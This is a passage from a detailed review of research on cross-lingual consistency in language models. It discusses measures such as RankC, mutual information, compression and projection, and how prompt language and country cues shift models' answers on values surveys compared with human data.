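Researchers first developed measures of cross-lingual agreement for factual knowledge. In 2020, Jiang and colleagues counted the questions that a model answered correctly in at least one of two languages and calculated the share it answered correctly in both. The highest figure, for English and Dutch, was 34%. This measure misses cases in which a model gives the same wrong answer in both languages. Qi, Fernández and Bisazza (2023), in *Cross-Lingual Consistency of Factual Knowledge in Multilingual Language Models*, therefore ignored correctness and compared how the model ranked all the candidate answers. For a question with M candidates, their measure is

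RankC = Σ wⱼ · P@j, with wⱼ = e^(M−j) / Σ e^(M−k),

where both sums run from 1 to M and P@j is the share of the top j candidates that the two languages have in common. The weights fall quickly, so the top candidate counts most. With three candidates they are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If the languages swap the top two, RankC is 0.33, and if they swap the bottom two it is 0.88.

Qi and colleagues compared three models, all small and now obsolete, and found low consistency across languages in all of them. The lowest average was 25%, for BLOOM-3b, which is not far above the roughly 16% that two random rankings would score with about ten candidates per question. Consistency was higher between related languages and between languages that share a script. A fivefold increase in model size raised consistency by only two percentage points.

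RankC is still used in papers such as *Post-Training Language Models for Crosslingual Consistency* (2026) and *A Systematic Evaluation of Cross-Lingual Consistency Enhancement Methods in Multilingual Language Models* (2026), both of which are about making models more consistent. That aim makes sense for facts, because if a model names two different capitals for one country, at least one answer is wrong. RankC is less suitable for survey questions. It does not correct for chance agreement, it ignores the order of options on a scale, and a model that answers yes in one language and no in the other still scores 0.27 on a yes/no question.

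Moore, Deshpande and Yang applied the idea to values in *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?* (2024). They used GPT-4 to generate about 8,000 questions, counting translations, on topics such as euthanasia and women's rights in English, Chinese, German and Japanese. For each question, they found the distribution with the smallest average divergence from the answers in all the languages, and used that average to measure inconsistency. Averaging over all pairs of languages, which they mention as an alternative, is very similar. Their stated maximum for two options, 0.46, matches the square root of a divergence calculated with natural logarithms, so the published values are probably distances, although the formula defines a divergence.

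They concluded that large models, with at least 34 billion parameters, were relatively consistent across translations, paraphrases and related questions, and at least as consistent as people. The comparison with people doesn't cover translations, because multilingual participants were hard to find and all 165 participants answered in English. It was only an assumption that a fluent bilingual would answer similarly in both languages. Models without instruction tuning were also more consistent than tuned ones in most of the comparisons within English. This may mean little, because Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that untuned models answer almost uniformly, and two nearly uniform distributions are always close to each other.

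### Polyglots or multitudes

GPT-4's translations were a weakness of that study. Labat, Ollion and Yvon (2026) avoided machine translation in *Polyglots or Multitudes?*, which examines whether a multilingual model behaves like a polyglot, who gives the same answer in every language, or like a multitude of monolingual models with different values. They took their questions from the European Values Study, whose national teams had already translated them for interviews. They repaired errors in an existing collection of these questionnaires and released 142 questions in Czech, English, French, German, Norwegian, Portuguese, Russian and Spanish as the Multilingual European Value Survey (MEVS).

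The experiment used the 24 questions with five-point scales, which covered work, family, the environment and concern for other people's living conditions. Labat and colleagues put each question in all 120 possible orders of the options, with letters or numbers as labels, and with nothing, a space or a new line at the end of the prompt. Each question therefore had 720 prompts in each language and 5,760 across all languages. They took the label with the highest probability as the model's answer, so there was no random sampling.

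More than thirty open models first answered ten questions, and many of the smaller and untuned ones answered almost at random. Seven models gave their most common answer to more than 40% of the prompts, twice the chance rate, and then answered the other 14 questions. Across all 24 questions, this plurality agreement ranged from 40.2% for Llama 3.1 8B to 59.3% for Llama 3.1 70B. On a scale reduced to agree, neutral and disagree, it ranged from 64.4% to 77.4%. Random choice among the five options would give about 40% on the reduced scale (the paper lists 35%), because "agree" and "disagree" each cover two options.

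Plurality agreement mixes the effect of language with the effects of option order, labels and final character. A model that always agrees in four languages and always disagrees in the other four scores 50%, and so does one that wavers evenly in every language. To separate these cases, Labat and colleagues calculated the mutual information between the response R and the language L:

I(R; L) = H(R) − H(R | L).

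The mutual information between answer and language is H(R) − H(R | L), where H(R) is the entropy of the answers to a question over all prompts and H(R | L) is the average entropy within a single language. It is 1 bit for the model whose answers split cleanly by language, and zero for the model whose answers vary regardless of language.

On the three-point scale, the average over the 24 questions ranged from 0.187 bits for Llama 3.1 70B to 0.353 for Qwen2.5 7B. Language accounted for between a sixth and a third of the variation in each model's answers, calculated by dividing by the model's average entropy, while label type and final character accounted for almost none. Labat and colleagues also conclude that language was more informative than option order in all seven models, but this holds only for a normalised version of the measure. In the raw figures, order was more informative in four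 of the seven. The raw figures are somewhat biased towards order because each order covers only 48 prompts, and the normalised ones are biased against it because they divide by a quantity that grows with the number of possible orders, so it is safer to conclude that the two had effects of similar size.

The effect of language varied widely across questions. The table lists the four statements with the highest mutual information, averaged over the seven models, and the four with the lowest. The last column gives the share of language pairs with the same answer on the three-point scale, calculated from the published counts of each model's most common answer in each language.

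| Statement (shortened) | Mutual information with language, bits | Language pairs that match |
|---|---|---|
| You need a job to develop your talents fully | 0.56 | 47% |
| Caring for a seriously ill parent is mainly the adult child's duty | 0.43 | 55% |
| Work should always come before spare time | 0.39 | 44% |
| Having children is a duty to society | 0.38 | 56% |
| Some things in life matter more than protecting the environment | 0.16 | 93% |
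| Homosexual couples are as good parents as other couples | 0.15 | 96% |
| I would give up income to prevent pollution | 0.14 | 96% |
| Men have more right to scarce jobs than women | 0.12 | 100% |

The other 16 questions fell between 0.19 and 0.27 bits. On the question about scarce jobs, all seven models disagreed with the statement in all eight languages. On the question about talents, Qwen2.5 72B agreed in three languages, was neutral in four and disagreed in one. Answers to the claim that people exaggerate environmental threats varied almost as much overall as answers about a duty to have children, but language explained only half as much of the variation.

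Labat and colleagues suggest that safety training may explain the consensus, since it teaches models to reject discrimination and support environmental protection but may not cover work and family duties. They did not test this. They also did not compare the answers with the survey's human responses, so the divisions between languages may be unrelated to differences between Czechs, Germans and Norwegians.

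### A study that found almost no differences

Weeber, Ceron and Padó (2025), in *Do Political Opinions Transfer Between Western Languages?*, came close to the opposite conclusion. They took 239 statements from European voting advice applications, which match voters with parties, and asked models to agree or disagree in English, French, German, Italian and Spanish. They sampled 30 replies to each version of a prompt. They kept the six of 15 instruction-tuned models that passed more than half of their tests for stability under rewording. They then averaged the answers into positions on eight policy issues, such as migration and the welfare state.

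Overall, the models' answers were not significantly further left or right in any of the other four languages than in English. On the environment, answers in German, Italian and Spanish favoured protection significantly more than those in English. Among individual models, only Command R, Aya 23 and GPT-3.5 differed significantly between languages, and only on the environment and the welfare state.

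Matching answers could mean that a model has one set of opinions across languages, or separate sets that happen to coincide. To test this, Weeber and colleagues trained Phi-3.5 and Llama 3.1 8B to give more left-wing or more right-wing answers, using statements from English-language party manifestos. The answers shifted in all five languages, not just in English as would be expected if the opinions were separate. The only significant difference between languages afterwards was on the welfare state in the right-wing Llama. This is good evidence that training in English carries over to other languages, but weaker evidence that the original opinions were shared, because a model could start with different answers in each language and still shift by the same amount in all of them.

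This study may have found so little variation because its languages are similar, but that can't be the whole explanation. The MEVS experiment, which did find variation, also included English, French, German and Spanish, and its other four languages are European too. Czech or Russian could account for much of that variation, and a published breakdown by language pair would show whether either does.

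Larger differences appear among more distant languages. Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Same Values, Different Languages?*, measured four models' support for twelve "Chinese Social Values", such as patriotism and harmony, in dilemmas translated from Chinese into five other languages. Mistral 7B scored 88.1 in English and 91.4 in Russian but only 63.6 in Chinese. It learned mainly from English text, so the low score is more likely due to poor understanding of Chinese than to adaptation to Chinese speakers, which would presumably have raised the score. Qwen2.5 32B, which is better at Chinese, scored between 87.3 and 91.8 in the four languages with published averages.

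The screening out of unstable models is an even less likely explanation. Both studies did this, but Labat and colleagues calculated stability over all eight languages together, so their filter tended to remove models whose answers change with language. All seven models that passed still gave language-specific answers.

The difference in results probably comes mostly from the measurement method, because both studies tested Llama 3.1 8B. In Weeber and colleagues' study, the model showed no significant difference between languages on any of the eight policy issues before political training. In the MEVS experiment, language gave 0.258 bits of information about its answers, the third-highest figure of the seven. Weeber and colleagues used a model's average position on each issue, so opposite changes on individual welfare statements would cancel out, while the MEVS figures count changes question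 by question. Their significance test also treats the languages as separate groups, without pairing each statement with its translations. Differences between statements can then hide a small but regular effect of language, especially on an issue such as migration, which has only 16 statements.

The choice of topics adds to this, since voting advice applications deal with policy, while the MEVS questions that divided the languages most were about work and family duties. But it doesn't explain the results on the environment, which produced some of the strongest agreement in the MEVS experiment and the clearest differences in the voting statements. The results are compatible if language changes the answers to particular questions without making a model generally more left-wing or right-wing. Confirming that would require the same question-by-question analysis of both sets of answers.

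### What agreement leaves open

High agreement across languages is hard to interpret. In the political training experiment, the retrained models agreed across languages about as well as before, even though their positions had changed. A model can therefore be consistent because it applies one default, perhaps learned mostly in English, to every user. Whether that default counts as a stable value is partly a matter of definition, but agreement cannot show how firmly the model holds it or whose view it is.

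A model's answers can also agree across languages when they don't depend on the question. In the MEVS experiment, language gave only 0.015 bits of information about the answers of the untuned Llama 3.1 70B, less than for any of the seven selected models. But the order of the options gave 0.93 bits, because the model mostly chose by position in every language.

Low agreement is just as ambiguous. The model may have adapted to the speakers of each language, misunderstood some of the questions, or varied its answers at random. Comparing the variation between languages with the variation within each, as mutual information does, accounts for random variation. It can't separate adaptation from misunderstanding, because a model that consistently misreads a Czech question will give consistently different answers in Czech. Telling those two apart requires human answers, or at least a check that the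 model understood the question.

### Whether models should be consistent

Even a perfect measure of agreement would not show whether high agreement is good. Researchers who study medical questions have debated this explicitly, and *Perspectives on Cross-Lingual Consistency in LLMs for Medical Questions* (Bui, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues, 2026) divides them into two camps. One camp treats medical knowledge as independent of language, so its members translate an exam, keep the original answer key and count any deviation as an error. They argue that a patient who asks in Hindi may be harmed by getting a different answer from one who asks in English.

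Others reply that correct medical advice varies from place to place. American guidelines assess the risk of fractures from osteoporosis with a tool that has about ten variables, while guidelines in German-speaking countries use one with more than fifty. In a trial of a reproductive health chatbot for Indian women, dietary advice suited to India scored lower on a standard benchmark because it did not match a list of fish sold in the United States. But adapting to language alone is unreliable, because a question in Spanish could come from a doctor in Madrid or a health worker in rural Mexico.

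Bui and colleagues asked 348 professionals in Germany, Spain and the United States to choose between the two positions. On average across the countries, 61% of language-technology researchers and 54% of medical professionals chose consistency, compared with 19% of anthropologists. Among medical professionals, support ranged from 65% in Germany to 43% in the United States. The groups were small, and the forced choice did not separate what a model should recommend from how it should phrase it, so a respondent who wanted identical drug doses but different bedside manners had no good option. No published benchmark separates questions with one right answer everywhere, such as how a drug works, from those whose answer depends on local guidelines.

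It is harder to decide whether answers should match across languages when the questions are about values, because there is no answer key. A model's prediction of what Spaniards think should still be the same in every language, but no such standard exists for its own opinions. A model that gives the same opinion in every language treats all users alike but may impose one culture's view on them. If it adapts its opinion to the language, it may tell people what others who speak their language are supposed to believe.

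Bui and colleagues also put their survey question to 11 open models, which they told to answer as members of each profession in each country. The models overstated support for consistency, at 80% for language-technology researchers and 84% for medical professionals. The models' answers also changed with the prompt language. When answering as medical professionals, they chose consistency 84% of the time in English, 79% in Spanish and 69% in German, although the German medical professionals in the survey favoured it most.

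## How far and in what direction answers move

A researcher who wants to express a partial shift as a percentage has to decide what to divide the movement by. Suppose that on a ten-point question people in the United States average 7 and people in the matching country average 3, while a model averages 8.5 in English and 7.5 in the matching country's language. (All four numbers are invented.)

### One shift, several percentages

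Let u be the American average, h the matching country's average, e the model's answer in English and l its answer in the other language. The change in distance to the matching country is

|e − h| − |l − h| = 5.5 − 4.5 = 1 point.

Wedgwood and colleagues apply the same subtraction to whole answer distributions and call the result directional alignment. Dividing it by the starting distance, |e − h|, gives the share of the gap closed, which is 1/5.5, or 18%. But a researcher could also compare the shift with the difference between the two populations:

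(l − e) / (h − u) = −1 / −4 = 25%.

This second formula is an illustration that does not come from a paper. Both percentages are correct. The first means that the model's answers moved 18% closer to the matching country's answers. The second means that the model's answers differ between the two languages a quarter as much as people's answers do between the two countries.

Neither percentage shows that the model moved toward the matching country in particular. The model started outside the range between the two populations, so its shift brought it 1 point closer to both, and its distance from the Americans fell from 1.5 points to 0.5. If it had moved from 6 to 5 instead, the shift would still be 25% of the human gap, but the model would have ended up 1 point closer to the matching country and 1 point further from the Americans.

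Random answers could also lower a model's average from 8.5 in English to 7.5 in another language. Random answers on a scale from 1 to 10 average 5.5, so the model would average 7.5 if it answered at random a third of the time in the other language and otherwise answered as it does in English.

A model's answer can also move toward a country's figure, overshoot it, and end up farther away than it started. On the question about sex between unmarried adults, naming Russia moved the answer from Durmus and colleagues' model by roughly 240% of the starting gap, which left it about 42% farther from the Russian figure than before. A study that reports a percentage therefore has to specify whether it measured movement or change in distance.

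Expressing a model's shift as a percentage of the human gap becomes meaningless when that gap is tiny. If two countries' averages differ by only 0.1 points, a 1-point shift is 1,000% of the gap. One remedy is to add up the shifts and the gaps separately across all questions before dividing, but the questions with the largest shifts and gaps then dominate the result.

### How little of the movement shortens the distance

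Wedgwood and colleagues measured distances on a scale from 0 to 1. Switching from English to another language, with no country cue, moved the models' answers by 0.105 (Claude Sonnet 4.6) to 0.137 (GPT-5.4), but most of this movement did not bring them closer to the answers of people interviewed in that language. Only Gemini 2.5 Flash came closer on average, by 0.012 from a starting distance of 0.359, or about 3%. The other three models moved 0.005 to 0.034 further away.

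The change in distance cannot exceed the movement that produced it, so dividing the change by the movement gives, as another illustration, a rough measure of how well the movement was aimed. For Gemini, this ratio was 9% when only the language changed and 32% when the prompt also asked the model to predict how a person from the country would answer. These figures exclude the questions Gemini did not clearly answer, which were 15% of the total with a change of language alone and 21% with the prediction prompt.

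*DeepSeek's WEIRD Behavior* (Luther and Brown, 2025) reports larger effects of language, but its results show how much a total can depend on one model. (WEIRD stands for Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic.) Luther and Brown gave Hofstede's questionnaire to six models in English and Simplified Chinese, and collected 20 completed questionnaires per model and language. They told the models to answer as "an average person", without naming a country. They then calculated the six dimension scores and added up the absolute differences from each country's scores.

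| Model | Distance from China, English prompt | Distance from China, Chinese prompt | Share of gap closed | Change in distance from the US |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 240.00 | 89.25 | 63% | +27.75 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 298.50 | 233.50 | 22% | +51.00 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 245.25 | 195.75 | 20% | +69.00 |
| GPT-4o | 215.50 | 186.00 | 14% | +50.00 |
| GPT-5 | 222.75 | 213.00 | 4% | +21.75 |
| GPT-4 | 127.75 | 227.75 | −78% | −6.50 |
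| All six added together | 1,349.75 | 1,145.25 | 15% | +213.00 |

Luther and Brown report that prompting in Chinese instead of English reduced the six models' total distance from China by 15.2%. GPT-4.1 accounts for almost three quarters of that reduction, and the other five models' combined distance fell by only 5%. Averaging the six models' percentage changes gives a reduction of 7%. GPT-4, which was the closest to China in English, moved a long way from China when prompted in Chinese.

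The starting distances are also partly arbitrary. Hofstede's formulas include a constant for each dimension, and Luther and Brown chose these constants so that the models' scores would centre on 50. A different constant would change every distance from China, and so every percentage in the table, but not the movement between languages. The share of the gap that a model closes therefore depends partly on which other models the study included.

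### Toward the country, or somewhere else

Between English and Chinese, GPT-5's six scores moved by 57.75 points in total, but ended up only 9.75 points closer to China's. To see where the rest of the movement went, a researcher can split it into a part along the line from one population to the other and a part off that line. The formulas below are illustrations. With n questions, the projection of the model's movement onto the line, as a share of the distance between the two populations, is

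t = Σ (lᵢ − eᵢ)(hᵢ − uᵢ) / Σ (hᵢ − uᵢ)²,

and the movement off the line is

√( Σ [ (lᵢ − eᵢ) − t·(hᵢ − uᵢ) ]² ),

with all sums running over the questions. On a single question, t is the 25% calculated earlier. The next table adds two more invented questions.

| | United States | Matching country | Model in English | Model in the other language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question 1 | 7 | 3 | 8.5 | 7.5 |
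| Question 2 | 5 | 8 | 5 | 5 |
| Question 3 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 9 |

The populations differ by −4, 3 and 0 points, and the model moves by −1, 0 and 4. The projection is 4/25, or 16%. This is lower than the 25% on the first question alone because the model did not move on the second, where the populations also differ. The third question adds nothing to the projection because the populations agree on it, but it accounts for nearly all of the 4.0 points of movement off the line between them. The model moved toward the matching country as measured by the projection, but its Euclidean distance from that country rose from 6.3 to 6.7.

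Large movement off the line suggests that language is changing the answers for reasons unrelated to how these two populations differ. For example, the question may be mistranslated, or the model may understand it less well in the other language.

*Accurate in space, unreliable in time* similarly separates direction from size, but for historical change. The experiment asked four models, in English, for the answers of 40 countries' populations in past survey years, then compared each country's actual path on the cultural map with the path from the model's answers. It measured direction by the cosine of the angle between the two movements (1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles) and size by the ratio of their lengths. The cosine times the ratio gives the projection, so researchers could apply the same two measures to a change of language.

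The models mostly got the direction right, with median cosines between 0.71 and 0.89, but moved too little. For the ten countries that had changed steadily in one direction, the median ratio was between 0.45 and 0.68. Most countries had moved toward secular and self-expression values, so a model could get a high cosine by moving every country that way. When the researchers shuffled the periods in which each model's steps took place, only Gemini 3.6 Flash and Claude Opus 4.8 matched the survey significantly better in the original order. A language study would have the same problem if every language other than English moved the answers in a similar direction, so it needs a comparison with non-matching countries.

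*Prompt and Prejudice* (2026), a Princeton senior thesis, tested eight models on the cultural map with eight countries. Naming the country often brought a model's answers closer to that country's, but here too a shorter distance and the correct direction did not always go together. The thesis varied country cues and not the prompt language, so it supports measuring both distance and direction but does not estimate either for a change of language.

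The direction of a language effect can also differ between models. In the main test of language in *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?*, switching from English to a country's own language made Claude's answers more collectivist and Gemini's more individualist. The statistical evidence for the Gemini shift is only moderate (p = 0.034). If both effects are real, the two models can be moving toward the same population only if that population's values lie between theirs.

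*Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) found no common direction either, using the Political Compass, an online questionnaire with economic and social axes. Between English and Spanish, GPT-3.5 moved up the economic axis and Mistral Large moved down it, so an average over models would hide these shifts. Qwen-2.5 showed no clear shift on either axis between any two languages. Switching from English to Spanish or French reversed the order of 40% to 50% of the pairs of models, depending on the language and axis. The clearest shifts are unlikely to be random variation, because they were more than twice as large as their standard deviation across four runs.

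### When differences between countries come out too small

With more than two countries, a researcher can compare the spread of the model's answers across countries with the spread of the human averages. Compression is the ratio of the two standard deviations:

compression = SD of the model's answers across countries / SD of the human averages across countries.

A compression of 1 means that the model's answers differ as much as people's do, and a value below 1 means that they differ too little. Compression measures only the size of the differences, so checking which countries score higher or lower takes a separate measure, such as a correlation. Suppose people in three countries average 3, 5 and 7. A model that answers 4.5, 5 and 5.5 has a correlation of 1 but a compression of 0.25. A model that answers 7, 5 and 3 has a compression of 1 but a correlation of −1, because it reverses the order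 of the countries.

Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling (2026), in *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms*, measured both how far and in what direction models' answers move. They used a survey in which more than 25,000 people in 90 societies rated how appropriate 15 everyday behaviours are in each of ten situations, such as arguing at a party. Four models estimated each society's average rating for each of the 150 scenarios, on the survey's scale from −2.5 to 2.5. Every prompt contained a country cue, and the models were not asked for their own ratings.

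With English prompts, the models made societies look less than half as different from one another as the survey did. Compression was 0.43 for GPT-5.4, 0.47 for Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and 0.49 for GPT-5. The models also reproduced the pattern of differences poorly, with average correlations between 0.23 and 0.33. Sampling error in the survey explains little of this. After correcting for it, Eriksson and colleagues found compression between 0.47 and 0.54. When they also allowed for noise in the models' answers, the correlations were between 0.26 and 0.40.

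Within each society, the models' ratings varied 33% to 58% more across scenarios than the survey's did, so the models were not simply avoiding extreme numbers. Their ratings also correlated with the survey's at 0.83 or higher. The models could predict that people everywhere find some behaviours more acceptable than others, but were much worse at predicting which societies object more. GPT-5 did best on kissing, where its correlation with the survey averaged 0.62, and worst on talking, at 0.07. A plausible explanation, which the authors call provisional, is that people write more about cultural differences in vulgar behaviour than about where people may talk.

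The human samples in this comparison were not nationally representative, and on average 70% of a society's respondents were students. But the student averages were almost identical to the averages for all respondents, and asking GPT-5 specifically about university students raised its correlation only from 0.28 to 0.30.

Compression is less severe in some other studies that name the country. On the cultural map, *Accurate in space, unreliable in time* found compression in only three of eight combinations of model and axis. The lowest ratio was 0.65, for Claude Opus 4.8 on the traditional-to-secular axis. That study used newer models and a different way of asking, but its choice of questions may explain more of the difference, since people write far more about religion, abortion and homosexuality than about reading a newspaper on a bus.

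Other research on broad values and attitudes, however, has found that models undershoot. In *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas* (2026), models asked to answer as a person from a given country moved toward that country's position on the map but consistently stopped short of it. In *Large Language Models Predict Human Well-being* (2025), four models predicted individual people's life satisfaction. After accounting for income, health and other characteristics, the effect of country ranged from −2.1 to +1.0 in the real data. All four models substantially understated these differences, even though the prompts stated where each person lived.

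### Whether local languages restore the differences

Eriksson and colleagues also tested whether using English prompts had led them to underestimate the models' knowledge. For 16 societies and 30 scenarios, they repeated the task in a language used for each society's survey. Compression rose from 0.46 to 0.58 for GPT-5, from 0.41 to 0.72 for GPT-5.4, from 0.41 to 0.82 for Claude Opus 4.6 and from 0.47 to 0.58 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Using local languages therefore closed between about a fifth and just over two-thirds of the gap to 1.

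The match with the survey's pattern improved less. Correlations with the survey rose by 0.04 to 0.12, with the smallest rise for Claude, whose answers had spread out the most. Average errors fell by 0.02 to 0.11 points, but for three of the four models the uncertainty interval included an increase in error.

Answers can spread out without becoming more accurate if a language changes how a model uses the rating scale. Suppose a model gives harsher ratings to everything in Turkish. If it rates Turkish norms only in Turkish and German norms only in German, that harshness will look like a difference between Turks and Germans. To separate the effect of language from differences between societies, Eriksson and colleagues had models rate the norms of four societies (Brazil, China, Germany and Turkey) in all four of their languages. When all four societies are rated in Turkish, any general harshness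 in Turkish affects them equally, so it doesn't change the differences between them.

The table shows the results for 28 scenarios. Compression counts only the differences that appeared in both of two repetitions, which removes most of the random variation. The slope measures how closely the models' differences between societies followed the survey's. Its formula has the same form as the projection above, but with several societies instead of two. A slope of 1 would mean that the model recovered the surveyed differences in full. In the middle column, compression is the average over the four single-language conditions.

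| Model | Compression, all in English | Compression, all in one other language (average) | Compression, each in its own language | Slope, all in English | Slope, each in its own language |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.47 | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.35 | 0.28 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.75 | 0.21 | 0.36 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.41 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.41 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.65 | 0.48 | 0.53 |

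For GPT-5.4, the whole increase in spread came from giving each society a different language, since using any one language for all four left the average at 0.36. For Claude, more than half of the increase appeared when all four societies shared a language other than English. The added variation followed the survey more closely in only two models, GPT-5.4 and Gemini. Claude's slope hardly changed although its compression nearly doubled, and GPT-5's slope fell.

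Even the two gains, 0.16 for GPT-5.4 and 0.05 for Gemini, are uncertain, because each is only as large as its standard error. They also don't clearly depend on matching the language to the society. GPT-5.4 had a slope of 0.39 when it rated all four societies in German, slightly better than its 0.36 when it rated each in its own language. Gemini's slope was 0.53 both when it rated all four in Portuguese and when it used the matching languages.

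Algeria and Saudi Arabia provide a simpler test, because people in both countries answered the same Arabic questionnaire. Even if Arabic prompts helped a model recall what Arabic speakers think, the model might still not distinguish one Arabic-speaking society from another. None of the four models recovered the surveyed differences between the two countries in either language, although every prompt named the country. The slopes ran from −0.02 to 0.10 in English and from −0.19 to 0.06 in Arabic. The comparison leaves out kissing, the behaviour on which GPT-5 did best, because the survey did not ask about it in Saudi Arabia.

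### Answers that vary without preserving national differences

Eriksson and colleagues named each society in their prompts, so their experiment measures what a language adds to a country cue. In *Multilingual large language models and cultural diversity*, Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli (2026) tested language without a country cue and asked for the model's own answers. They used 13 questions from the WVS and EVS about whether acts such as cheating on taxes, divorce and political violence can be justified, on a scale from 1 (never) to 10 (always). They asked one small OpenAI model, gpt-4o-mini, each question ten times, using the official questionnaire wording in the languages that interviewers had used in each country.

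To compare countries, Vicario and colleagues weighted each language by its share of a country's interviews. Switzerland's score, for example, is about 70% German, 25% French and 5% Italian. They then measured how far apart each pair of countries is in the survey and in the model's answers, and subtracted one from the other:

Δ = distance in the survey − distance in the model's answers.

A positive Δ means that the model makes the two countries look more alike than they are.

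The model's answers varied substantially between languages, and languages with similar answers did not clearly belong to the same family. But the variation did not reproduce the differences between countries. Distances between WEIRD countries and the rest were smaller in the model's answers than in the survey, while distances within each group were about the same or slightly larger. The model's answers matched the survey best for English-speaking and Western European countries.

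The overall figures combine opposite results on different topics. The model condemned cheating on taxes, taking bribes and similar acts almost without exception in every language, so its answers barely differed between countries. On homosexuality, abortion, divorce, euthanasia and casual sex, its answers clustered around those of WEIRD countries, and Vicario and colleagues trace most of the lost difference between WEIRD and non-WEIRD countries to these questions. They state at one point that the model was more restrictive on these questions than people outside WEIRD countries, but this is probably a sign error, because their definition of the deviations and the clustering around more permissive countries both imply that it was more permissive.

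On political violence, a category with only one question, the model's answers varied more than people's, the reverse of compression. People in nearly all countries rejected political violence, but the model's answers ranged from rejection to intermediate acceptance depending on the language. Vicario and colleagues suggest that the answers depend on how the model interprets the term, including how severe the violence is. If so, much of the variation may come from the wording in each language rather than from values. An average over all 13 questions could show less compression because the model exaggerated differences on a question where people largely agree.

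The design also assigns the model's Spanish score to Argentina, Chile and Mexico alike, so the distance between them is always zero. An experiment that varies only the prompt language cannot detect differences between countries that share a language unless its prompts also reflect national varieties of that language.

Eriksson and colleagues asked for predictions, so a compression below 1 is an error in their study. Vicario and colleagues asked for the model's own opinions, and someone who wants a model to express the same views in every language would want a compression of 0 there.

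## What the shift is compared with

Researchers judge a shift against a baseline, which is a condition or population, and different baselines can lead to different conclusions from the same data. For example, a Turkish prompt may bring a model's answers closer to Turks' answers than an English prompt does, yet leave them closer to Americans' answers than to Turks'. A Hindi prompt may bring them just as close to Turks' answers as the Turkish prompt does.

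In *LLMs and Cultural Values* (2026), Rigouts Terryn and Bulté put 63 questions to ten models in 11 languages. They took 39 questions from the World Values Survey (WVS) and 24 from the Values Survey Module (VSM), had native speakers check the translations, and ran every prompt 12 times. They did the experiments between November 2024 and April 2025 on models such as GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3, which all have successors now.

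Some prompts changed only the language. Others contained a country cue ("reply from the perspective of an American person"), either in English or in the country's own language. The prompts without a country cue still included an instruction to reply as a human, because without it models switched between answering as people and as machines. GPT-4, for example, sometimes rated leisure time as very important and sometimes as not important at all, with the explanation that an AI doesn't need any.

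To compare models with countries, Rigouts Terryn and Bulté averaged a model's answers to each of 23 WVS questions and correlated these 23 averages with the average answers of each country's respondents. They then averaged the correlations over the ten models.

### The model's answers in English

Most studies use the model's English answers as the baseline. In English, with no country cue, the models' profiles correlated at 0.82 with Americans' and at 0.08 with Turks'. Turkish prompts raised the correlation with Turks to 0.28, a gain of 0.20. Across all ten languages other than English, the average gain was 0.09. The correlation rose for eight of the ten countries, most of all for India (by 0.28), and fell for Germany (by 0.05) and Russia (by 0.07).

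These gains show that a model's answers usually match a country better in its own language than in English. The English answers are a default with its own profile, not a neutral baseline to which another language adds a culture. That profile was close to Germans and the Dutch (0.81 each) as well as Americans. Dutch prompts therefore had little room for improvement and gained only 0.03, whereas India started at −0.03. Each gain over English partly reflects how far the population is from the model's default.

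The English baseline also can't show that the matching language caused a gain. Hindi prompts gave a correlation of 0.30 with Turks and Arabic prompts gave 0.33, both slightly higher than Turkish. Any of the three languages would have appeared to improve the match with Turks if it had been compared only with English. The gain must also exceed the noise floor, measured with paraphrases or repeated runs in English.

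### Naming the country

A prompt that names the country in English shows how well a model can reproduce a population's answers without using that population's language. If the model does much better with this prompt than with one that only uses the local language, the weak effect of language is not simply due to ignorance of the country. A prompt that names the country in the local language shows what the language adds once the model has been told whom to imitate.

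Luther and Brown used Hofstede's questionnaire to test all these combinations for China. The table gives the distances from China's scores, summed over six models.

| | No country cue | China named |
|---|---|---|
| English prompt | 1,349.75 | 947.75 |
| Chinese prompt | 1,145.25 | 1,059.00 |

Naming China reduced the distance from Chinese scores by 30% in English prompts but by only 8% in Chinese prompts. Chinese prompts that named China were 22% closer than the English default. A study with only those two conditions would have attributed that reduction to the combination of language and country name, even though naming China in English reduced the distance more. Naming the United States in English slightly increased the distance from American scores, from 654.75 to 682.25, probably because the models were already close to them.

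Wedgwood and colleagues tested newer models to measure what country cues add to a change of language. They used 101 WVS questions and 13 combinations of language and country, such as Arabic with Jordan. One prompt changed only the language. The others, also in the local language, said that the user came from the country, asked the model to answer as if it came from there, or asked how someone from there would answer. The table shows how much closer the answers to each prompt were to the survey's than the model's English answers were, on a scale from 0 to 1.

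| Model | Language only | User's country stated | Model answers as a person from there | Model predicts a person's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | −0.005 | 0.007 | 0.031 | 0.073 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.010 | 0.018 | 0.019 | 0.019 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.012 | 0.038 | 0.059 | 0.075 |
| Qwen3-235B | −0.034 | −0.007 | 0.020 | 0.034 |

Every country cue did better than language alone, but the answers changed much more than they improved. Telling the models the user's country changed their answers by 0.150 to 0.169 but brought them at most 0.038 closer, and it moved Qwen's answers slightly further away. Claude's answers changed more when it predicted a person's answer than when it was told the user's country (0.209 against 0.150), but they were almost equally close in both cases.

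The gains were largest for countries such as Jordan, Egypt, India and China, and smallest for Great Britain, Canada and the United States. For these last three, Qwen's predictions were further from the survey than its English answers. Wedgwood and colleagues suggest that models handle large, obvious contrasts better than fine distinctions between similar countries. The choice of baseline is a simpler explanation for part of the pattern, because predictions had less room to improve for countries whose survey answers were already close to the English answers, but it can't explain why Qwen got worse.

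The results by topic suggest more clearly that the models capture obvious contrasts. When predicting people's answers, GPT-5.4 and Qwen both came 0.187 closer to the survey on questions about religion and science, but Qwen moved 0.022 further away on questions about trust and institutions. Training for one language did not remove the difficulty either. Jais, a small model built for Arabic, moved 0.022 further from the survey when predicting the answers of people in three Arabic-speaking countries, while the four larger models all came closer.

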